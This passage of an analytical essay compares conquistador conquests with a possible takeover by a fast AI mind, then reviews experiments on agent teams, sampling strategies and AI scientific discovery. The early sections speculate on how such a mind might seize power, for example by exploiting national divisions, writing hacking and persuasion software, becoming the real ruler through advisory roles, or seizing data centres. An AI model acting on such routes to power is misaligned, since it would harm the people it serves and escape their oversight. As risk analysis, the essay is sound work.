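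Townsend's work undermines that reason. Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week after reaching the capital, but he had a motive to say so. The Spanish king could legally annex only lands that submitted willingly or lost a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before the city rebelled. Another conquistador recalled that Cortés let nobody go further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission, which would be odd if the Spaniards already ruled the empire. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when Narváez arrived, which would mean Cortés spent most of those months as a guest.

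Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes of the Spanish victories, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one had been missing. In Peru, disease and disunity are hard to separate, because an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought over the throne. Afonso's campaigns show that Europeans could seize ports without an epidemic, but not that a few hundred men could have taken an empire that way.

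### What carries over to a fast mind

The Europeans did not need to be more intelligent than the people they conquered. Townsend traces their technology to an earlier start in farming, which resulted from the wild plants that happened to grow in Eurasia. A human-level mind could therefore, in principle, defeat a much larger society without superhuman ideas, provided it had some equivalent of the Europeans' ships and steel.

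The Spanish had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, but these were the work of a civilisation of many millions of people. It is not obvious what equivalent advantage a fast mind would have. It would start out inside the civilisation it opposed, and would need somebody else's factory to make any weapon it designed. The main exception is software. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might need only better programs for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people. A fast mind could write those largely at its own speed, though it would still have to obtain the drones.

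Cortés also relied on reinforcements. He landed with about 500 men and began the siege with about 1,000 Spaniards, at least half of whom must have joined him after the landing. Townsend thinks the Aztecs could have destroyed his expedition but would have lost to a later one, because Spain could keep sending more. A fast mind with no copies would have no such replacements if people disconnected it.

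Speed could partly make up for a lack of experience. Pizarro reached Cajamarca the day before the ambush, and a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would have had the equivalent of more than two years to plan it. Such a mind could also read every published history of coups and alliances within days. However, its opponents have access to the same books and would already be familiar with the idea of a hostile AI.

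Speed would help less in winning allies. Cortés took about 200 days to get from the coast to the capital, which would feel like some 550 years to the fast mind. But a fast mind that knew the languages would not need interpreters, as Cortés did, and could negotiate with hundreds of leaders at once and think for hours about each reply.

A fast human-level mind would have many divisions to exploit. The world has about 200 countries and many competing companies, and some would welcome a powerful adviser. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers gradually become its real rulers. The people who own the computers could in theory switch their adviser off. The Tlaxcalans had a similar opportunity in July 1520, when a few hundred exhausted Spaniards arrived at their border. They could have killed them all,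 but they still wanted the Spaniards' help against Tenochtitlan.

Division among defenders does not always help an invader. One commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* argued that the Spaniards did worse against the Maya because fragmentation had made the Maya more resilient. The Maya had no emperor to kidnap and no capital whose fall would end the war, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. In this respect the modern world is more like the Maya than the Incas, although a few data centres, banks and power grids are important enough that an invader might be tempted to seize them as the Spaniards seized the Inca emperor.

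### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the objection that he picked his cases selectively. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of similar empires that the conquistadors had failed to take. He also found Afonso by predicting that a third such story must exist and then looking for one. That is better than choosing all three cases in advance, but a search for successful conquerors will miss those who failed.

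Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Narváez led one of the failures in 1528, eight years after he lost to Cortés. He took about 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons that had helped bring down the Aztecs, but found no rich empire and no lasting allies. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks killed nearly everyone, including Narváez, and only four of the men reached Mexico.

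Experience did not guarantee success either. Pedro de Alvarado, who had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico, tried to take the northern part of the Inca Empire for himself in 1534. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes, found that a rival Spaniard had got there first, and went back to Guatemala (Dyck, 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*).

Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Three successes and twelve failures would be a 20% success rate, which is enough to support his claim that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and a 20% chance of losing the world would be terrifying. But the true rate could be far lower, because nobody has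 counted all the small groups of rebels, pirates and adventurers who attacked a large society and lost. The successes are also not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

An AI might also attack before it was strong enough to win. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* argues that Cortés gambled recklessly because he feared that another Spaniard would conquer the Aztecs first, and that AIs with rivals could do so for the same reason. People might defeat the first AI that attacked, and they would learn from the attempt. News of it would cross the world in minutes, whereas the Incas had heard nothing about Tenochtitlan eleven years after it fell.

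## Controlled experiments with one AI agent and with many

Researchers can give the same task to one AI agent and then to a team of agents, whereas they can't rerun the conquest of Mexico with half as many Spaniards. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and reading the results.

In the most useful of these experiments, the single agent and the team get the same computing budget, which researchers call matched compute. Suppose three agents have 1,600 tokens of thinking each, and a single agent has 4,800 to use in the same time. The single agent is then much like a mind that thinks three times as fast as each member of the team. Teams sometimes win by a wide margin, although they could at best match the single agent if the parallel exponent λ never exceeded 1.

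### Six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The teams had up to four members and worked in these ways:

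- Independent agents each attempted the task, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
- A central coordinator gave out parts of the task and checked the results.
- Debating agents all exchanged messages with one another over several rounds.
- Hybrid teams had a central coordinator, but the workers could also write to each other.

The table gives the change in success rate for two of these arrangements, relative to a single agent:

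| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debate was the best arrangement for web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all combinations, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously between tasks.

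The logs show the reasons for the two extreme results. The analysis of a merger can be split into independent parts, so one agent can follow the regulators and the news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effects on the business. Crafting in Minecraft is a short chain of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the grid and crafted the wall. A team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but any agent could see both immediately, so only the third agent did anything useful.

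Teams also spent much of their effort communicating. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with a central coordinator took 27.7. Each had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning for the whole task, so the single agent had nearly 670 per turn and the team about 170. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts that a team of ten would take 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens for each, or a sentence or two.

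The budgets did not match exactly. The single agent and the coordinated team had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used more tokens in total, presumably for messages. The extra tokens make the teams' losses in the table look worse and their gains a little less impressive.

In the financial task, a single agent with the whole budget had enough tokens to read the news, then the filings, then everything else, but it searched too narrowly. The team did better because each agent searched different sources under its plan, and a fast mind could follow the same plan by itself.

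### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to help only when a single agent succeeded on fewer than about 45% of the tasks. One way to understand this is to suppose that teamwork rescues 18% of the tasks that a single agent would fail and spoils 22% of the tasks it would get right. If the single agent's success rate is p, the team gains when

0.18(1 − p) > 0.22p

which means when p is below 0.45. A better agent leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. The two percentages are invented, but any such pair produces a break-even point.

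The figure of 45% comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's success rate exceeds the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If 0.236 is held fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it.

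The rule also conflates a single agent's success rate with whether the work is sequential. Minecraft crafting is above the threshold, at 56.8%, but teams failed at it because the work was sequential. Debating teams improved results on office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases, though each set had only 20 tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

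They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate from the logs how much extra work resulted when agents' mistakes affected the rest of the task. They are not ratios of failure rates, which differed much less. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks overall, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for single agents. Coordinated teams failed 53.7%, practically the same as single agents.

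A coordinator caught some kinds of mistake. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for coordinated teams. The independent teams were a particularly weak design because nobody compared their answers or took a vote.

The full statistical model has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simple model based only on the AI's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination barely improve the prediction. The full model is more useful for choosing between arrangements. It identified the best one in 87% of the combinations held back for testing, while a model based on ability alone did so in 54%. The full model predicted success rates poorly on a kind of task it had not been fitted to.

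### One agent in every role

A single agent can imitate some teams by playing each member in turn. Li (2026) tested this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by turning the members' instructions into "skills", written procedures that one agent can choose from. For example, a team for school mathematics had one agent to break a problem into steps, another to do the calculations and a third to check them. The single agent did all three jobs in one response.

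| Task | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Short programs | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The single agent also took about half as long on average. It saved most of the tokens a team would use, because a team has to repeat the task and earlier results to each member. The score for short programs means little, because Li checked only that the code was valid Python, not that it worked. The other two results are more convincing, although the model, GPT-4o mini, was already old and the tasks were easy.

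For such a replacement, Li requires that the members' work fit into a sequence and that they all see the same history and run on the same model. By these conditions, one agent can replace a production line or a writer and a critic, but not a debate between opponents, a team whose members have private information, or several independent attempts at a problem.

An agent with many skills also has to choose the right one. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked them to pick one for each request. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with 20 skills or fewer, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similarity between skills caused most of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but replacing half of them with near-duplicates of the rest lowered accuracy by 18 to 30%.

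Sorting the skills into categories helps. If an agent first chooses among ten categories and then among 20 skills, and makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it finds the right skill about 90% of the time. Newer models probably choose better than GPT-4o did. Still, the experiment supports the earlier worry that a fast mind trained in hundreds of specialities might not think to use the one it needs.

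### How many agents are too many?

Kim and colleagues also varied the team size from one agent to nine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from a coordinated team of more than five, and its debating teams did best with fewer agents than Flash needed.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, and counted the tokens used. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose. They call this the optimal team size and compare the pattern to Brooks's law.

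It is a strange definition of optimal. Suppose the job itself takes W tokens, which n agents share equally, and each agent also spends cn tokens on keeping up with the team. Then

tokens per agent = W/n + cn

which is lowest when n = √(W/c). If the lowest point is at eight agents, W must be 64c. The total is W + cn², so eight agents use twice as many tokens as the job needs, and 32 agents use 17 times as many. Tokens per agent fall at first simply because each agent has less to do. Extra agents might still be worth the cost if they finished sooner or built something better, but Wu and colleagues did not measure speed or quality as they added agents.

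One experiment compared a structured team of AI agents with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on five applications. A coordinator ran the team, and the specialists had little direct contact with each other. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, and both used almost the same number of tokens. The team took 34% longer on average, mostly because of one application. With so few tasks, the difference in functions completed could easily be due to chance.

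Some of the losses in teams may come from poor teamwork rather than from the work itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them had to share a job. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports tests of eight models in a simple simulation where agents were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping a teammate. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Explicit rules for sharing information roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed through lack of competence, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had failed to cooperate.

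Developers can work on these problems, so the results for current agents do not establish a permanent law of team size. The rapid growth in the number of messages is harder to avoid.

### Revising an answer or starting again

An agent that has finished a problem and has budget left can revise its answer or start again without referring to it. Researchers call revising sequential sampling. They call starting again parallel sampling, because several copies of the agent can make fresh attempts at the same time.

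Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared parallel sampling, where a model starts each attempt afresh, with sequential sampling, where it sees its earlier answers. They tested both on competition mathematics and programming, with up to eight answers to each problem, and fresh attempts did better. Giving the sequential method the same system for choosing a final answer as the parallel one narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. The length of the earlier answers did not explain the gap either, since putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of a problem made no real difference to accuracy.

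The main cause was that the models stopped exploring. In one problem, a model had to count the triples of numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3^7, and give the last three digits of the count. It wrongly assumed that the sums were spread evenly over the possible remainders, and answered 147 in both its seventh and eighth attempts. The right answer was 735. After several revisions, models often used fewer than 2,000 tokens for thinking before they repeated themselves. Comparing equal numbers of answers therefore exaggerates the advantage of starting again, because later revisions often involved less thinking.

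With better feedback, revision caught up with fresh attempts for two of the three models. Gu and colleagues showed the models exactly which tests their programs had failed, including tests that are normally hidden. A fast mind with a good way to check its work might therefore benefit from long revision.

A single fast mind can also make fresh attempts, so their success is not evidence for numbers over speed. A copy that runs eight times as fast can make eight attempts, one after another, in the time that eight ordinary copies take to make one each. It only has to start each attempt without a memory of the last, which is easy for software but would be almost impossible for a fast person.

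A model may well benefit from a longer chain of thought up to a point, and from a fresh start after that. This would reconcile these results with earlier experiments, which Liu and colleagues cite in support of the serial scaling hypothesis, where longer reasoning beat a vote among shorter attempts. Those experiments lengthened the reasoning before the model gave its first answer, when each step could still build on the last. Gu and colleagues let the models reason for as long as they liked before the first answer, then measured what happened when they had to answer again.

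### Getting out of a rut

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studied the same problem over up to 60 rounds of revision. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues looked for "attractors", groups of similar answers that a model rarely leaves once it reaches them. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, an average of 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within the first four rounds. An attractor is harmless if its answers are right, but many were wrong.

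The remedy was to switch at random between three models, which lowered the proportion of runs stuck within four rounds by about 21 percentage points. The share of problems for which a correct answer appeared at some point was 3.3 percentage points higher in the mixed runs than in the same number of fresh attempts. Two of the models were much weaker than the third, so they seem to have helped by disrupting its reasoning rather than by solving the problems themselves. In one experiment, exploration worked best when the strong model gave about five-sixths of the answers.

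A run can find a correct answer and still end with a wrong one, because a model that breaks up wrong lines of thought can also break up right ones, as often happened with simple mixtures. Rance and colleagues raised final accuracy by a little over two percentage points on two of the tests by relying more on the strong model as the run went on.

Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams. On web research, coordinated teams that mixed strong and weak models did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of only the strong model, and debating teams did only 2 points better. This fits the results of Rance and colleagues fairly well, because a different point of view helps with finding ideas, but a weak model is a liability if it also has to do part of the work. A lone fast mind is roughly like a model working without other models. It could occasionally ask people for suggestions, and it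 would need so few that people's slowness might not matter much.

### How the choice of answer matters

Fresh attempts are valuable only if somebody can recognise the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly one time in ten and gives the same wrong answer three times in ten. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

so a reliable test would usually find the solution. A majority vote would usually choose the wrong answer, and more attempts would make it more certain to do so. Twenty copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for 20 people with different habits of thought.

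Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, observed this with small language models. As the number of attempts rose to 128, the chance of a right answer rose for some questions, fell for others, and stayed the same for many. In 78 of the 84 combinations of model, test and method of choosing an answer that they examined, the average question needed less than half the number of attempts that was best for the whole test.

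Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared several ways to spend a larger budget. They gave five inexpensive models up to two or four times the budget of a single answer. This budget also had to cover choosing an answer. The table shows the average change in the success rate, in percentage points. Only two of the models had enough memory for revision.

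| Tasks | Two attempts, simple choice | Three attempts, judged by the same model | One attempt, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Office tasks | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

In programming, the simple way to choose was to run both programs on the examples that came with the problem and keep the one that passed more. This never turned a success into a failure. Asking a model to judge three programs did worse than making a single attempt, mainly because the judge often failed to return a usable choice.

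Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same sets of three programs. At least one of the three was correct in 457 of 500 cases. The judge's choices gave 376 correct submissions. Keeping the first program whenever the judge failed to choose gave 437, and using the examples instead of a judge gave 453. The same amount of thinking had gone into the programs each time. A comparison of one agent with many can therefore favour either, depending on how the experimenter selects the final answer.

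In the office and command-line tasks, unlike the others, agents could not undo their actions. The models either compared several plans and carried out one, or reviewed their work every two turns. Neither method helped on average. In the office tasks, the strongest of the inexpensive models fell from 78 successes out of 160 to 55 when it kept reviewing its work. Some of the other models rarely produced a usable plan, so the results are weak evidence about whether comparing good plans would help.

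Extra attempts also did not make up for a large difference in ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems with one attempt each. The best of the cheaper models solved 52 with the larger budget and, at full price, cost more per problem. On office tasks, Opus succeeded 148 times out of 160 and the cheaper models at most 82 times. The earlier chess calculations gave a similar result for players with more time but less skill.

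### What a fixed budget leaves out

A fixed computing budget makes sense for a company deciding how to use its chips, but it is less suited to comparing a fast mind with humanity. When a university hires another scientist, the scientists already there can still think as much as before. Extra people need food and salaries, but each adds a whole brain's worth of thinking.

Giving every agent its own full budget would remove this handicap, but the agents would still use tokens to talk to each other. At 4,800 tokens each, the team of ten that Kim and colleagues extrapolated to would have 48,000 in total. Over 157 turns, that is about 300 tokens a turn, still less than half of what the single agent had per turn. A real organisation of ten people would avoid some of these turns by dividing up the work and letting each person work independently.

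The tasks were also short, so the agents, like the groups of strangers in psychology experiments, had little time to learn who was good at what. We can't tell from experiments with nine agents, or even 32, whether a thousand would specialise if they worked together for years. The experiments also compared one agent with many by matching tokens rather than calendar time, so we learn little from them about the effect of waiting for the physical world.

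### Building large software with many agents

Two efforts from early 2026 were much closer in size to real engineering projects. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported in January that it had run hundreds of agents on a single piece of software. At first, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file to avoid interfering with each other. They held their claims for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

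If that estimate is right, the parallel exponent was between

ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 0.23 and ln 3 / ln 20 ≈ 0.37

This is below the 0.4 to 0.55 that forecasters suggest for AI research and far below the 0.83 for chess programs. The engineers estimated it roughly rather than measuring it, and it describes a method they soon gave up.

Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which looked for work, and workers, which each finished one task and ignored the rest. Together they wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Outside programmers found that the published code did not at first compile and that it relied on existing open-source components. The length of a program is also a poor measure of progress, since a good engineer would try to do the same job in fewer lines. Cursor did not report how far a single agent would have got with the same budget.

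In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates the programming language C into instructions for a processor. The project took about two weeks, nearly 2,000 working sessions and $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, though it depended on an older compiler for some steps and produced slower code.

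There was no coordinator. Each agent picked a problem, left a note to claim it and merged its work with everyone else's. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could work on a different failure. Then they reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 of them were no more use than one.

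Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the older compiler, which was known to work, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in one of the files compiled with the new one. Different agents could look for different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again.

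## Experiments on discovery from limited evidence

Carlini's agents could check their compiler against an older one that already worked, but a new theory of nature has no known answer to check against. Researchers can get around this by hiding a known discovery from an AI and seeing whether it makes the discovery again. This is the closest thing to a practical test of the dispute about the falling apple.

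An AI that states the right law may have remembered it, inferred it from evidence it was given, or inferred it from experiments it chose. The difference matters because a 1,000-fold speed-up applies in full to inference but only partly to experiments, and it doesn't help when the AI merely remembers the law.

### Relativity from the library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described the best-known test in a public conversation at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026 (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He suggested training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant this as a test of whether an AI has all the mental abilities of a person, and thought success was still a few years away.

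Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld had proposed something similar a year earlier in *The Einstein Test* (2025). They published a fuller version with two computer scientists in May 2026. In this version, a committee picks a historical breakthrough and collects what people knew before it. The AI learns only from this collection, then gets a description of the problem scientists faced at the time. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

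The AI may also ask for experiments. A team of assistants gives it any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If it asks for something beyond the technology of the time, it can design another approach, which the assistants must then carry out. A pass would therefore show that reading and thinking were enough only if the judges also reported which experiments the AI had requested.

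The description of the problem could give too much away. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that, in physics, AI most lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent the right principles. A test that supplies the question cannot measure how well an AI chooses questions.

In one sense, Einstein has already passed Hassabis's test. He developed general relativity between 1911 and 1915 without making any measurements of gravity himself. A mind that thought as he did, but 1,000 times faster, would have done the same work in a day and a half. It could also have checked the theory against existing records of Mercury's orbit. But it would have had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test whether the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts, and that wait would have felt like 3,500 years. Few capable people can match Einstein, however, and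 nobody knows how many other discoveries could be made this way.

Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's researchers, doubts that a language model could do the same. *LLMs can't jump* uses general relativity as a case study. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, Zahavy argues that AI models learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and reality, and Newton's theory left hardly any gap. Its one known failure was Mercury's orbit, which an AI would have explained as astronomers did, by proposing an extra planet. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have thought of them.

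This concession matters because a model trained on text up to 1911 would already have the main assumption of general relativity. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that starlight bends. The mathematics of curved spaces had been in print for decades, though Einstein only learned about it in 1912, from his friend Marcel Grossmann. The model would still have to take the large step of connecting this mathematics to Einstein's idea, but a cutoff of 1906 would be a much better test of Zahavy's claim.

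Zahavy may also understate the evidence. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, which contradicts Einstein's special relativity of 1905. By 1889, Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in 20 million that gravity pulls on objects in proportion to their inertia. Newton's theory allows for this coincidence but does not explain it. To notice these clues, an AI would have to look for contradictions and coincidences as well as wrong predictions.

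Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest giving an AI everything that people know today and asking for a new breakthrough. The AI can't have read the answer, but there is also no known answer to check its work against. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page account of an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the project used about 400 million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, that is nearly seven years of full-time human thought. The theory gives finite answers to calculations that usually give infinite ones, and it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. One physicist called it a publicity stunt. Any theory of quantum gravity has to recover Einstein's equations, so settling whether this one is right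 would probably take a new measurement.

### Models trained on old text

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that this knowledge is especially likely to affect the answers when its connection with the question is indirect. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text.

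Michael Hla ran such an experiment with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text written before 1900. By Hla's account, when given observations from landmark experiments, the model generated a statement that light comes in definite quantities of energy and a suggestion that gravity and acceleration are equivalent on a small scale. Both are close to ideas that Einstein published in 1905 and 1907.

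They are weak evidence of discovery, though. Hla knew which experiments had led to the new physics, so he did part of the discovery himself by choosing what to show the model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from examples that a modern language model had written. Those examples could have given it some modern physics, or at least a modern sense of what matters.

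Hla himself calls the model too small for real reasoning. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 got 23.9% of a set of harder school science questions right, about the same as guessing among four answers. Size cannot be the only reason for the low score, because Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, got 51.6%. Qwen3-4B was trained on far more text, and on text much more like the questions.

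Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages, and this twin did better on average. On knowledge tests, leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the twin's lead.

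Poor transcription probably explains some of the rest. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from scanned pages transcribed by conventional software as from text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning of the software's output raised this to 70%.

They repeat Hassabis's question about relativity, but their test is more modest. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new programs. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, always with a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its training text almost certainly contained no Python, so this small success is better evidence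 of inference than GPT-1900's remarks about light.

Talkie's training data also included some information from after its cutoff date. An earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old ones can have recent introductions or footnotes.

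Luo and colleagues, who trained a similar model called TypewriterLM, tried to measure how much leaks through. They asked the models about historical events and counted the answers that contained correct information beyond what was in the question:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
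| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column can understate leakage, because a leak shows up only if the model recalls what it read. GPT-1900 recalls only about 13.5% of earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, then 0.2% correct answers would mean that about 0.2 / 0.135 ≈ 1.5% of the later events had leaked into its training. The same correction gives 1.7% for Talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. These figures are very rough, because no model gave correct answers about more than ten later events.

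In a test of whether a model can discover relativity, one leaked physics textbook could matter more than a thousand leaked news stories. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the library catalogue dated to the year their series began. Physics is especially prone to this error because so much of it first appeared in journals. *The Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so the same mistake would let in its 1920s articles on relativity.

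A failure would be hard to interpret too. Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mostly from English text, while Einstein published his early work in German. An English-only model with a 1911 cutoff might fail to discover general relativity simply because its training data lacked the papers Einstein was building on.

There may not be enough old text in any case. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody would have expected that model to derive general relativity. Current models learned to reason from far more text than survives from before 1911, so an AI may need a more efficient way to learn before it can pass Hassabis's test.

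### Albert's invented worlds

Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tested an automated scientist called Albert on newly invented laws, which it could not have remembered. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces the project, and ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) gives the detailed results.

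Albert divides its work among several agents. The first tries out the instruments. A "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and ways to test them, a "director" picks one, and a "technician" runs the experiment. They repeat this until the director thinks the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed.

Rowstron and Chadha tested Albert in five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had around five hidden rules, unlike those on Earth, and between three and six instruments. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all the causal ones. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and there were some that no model found.

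Scores rose considerably over the six months before the tests, but the scoring was generous. ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world. A model with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in any run would find two on average, but its best run out of three would average 2.9. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so a model could add guesses to its theory without losing points.

Albert had to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, and a single score cannot show which it did badly. When it missed a rule in the genetics world, it may have run the wrong crosses, or run the right ones and misread them. Giving one model's experimental records to another would help to show which had happened. If the second model found rules that the first had missed, the first had the evidence it needed but reasoned badly from it.

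The simulated instruments also returned results at computer speed, so Albert could run careless experiments in the five worlds and lose only a little time on each wasted one. A real laboratory might need three weeks for each experiment.

Another of ARIA's tests did penalise experiments, with each one lowering the final score by the same amount. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds, which interacted in unexpected ways, into a material whose quality could reach at most 100. Forty compounds make 780 pairs, so if each experiment lowered the score by a tenth of a point, trying every pair once would lower it by 78 points. The tenth of a point is an invented figure, but any fixed deduction penalises exhaustive searching. Albert had to decide which mixtures were worth trying and when to stop.

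In some versions Albert could write its own programs, such as one that searched for the best mixture, or save general advice for later runs. Each of four models was run 50 times on each version, and these additions helped surprisingly little. Some of the programs were useful, but others needed debugging that took up most of the run. A fast mind would finish the debugging sooner, but that would not improve its next choice of mixture.

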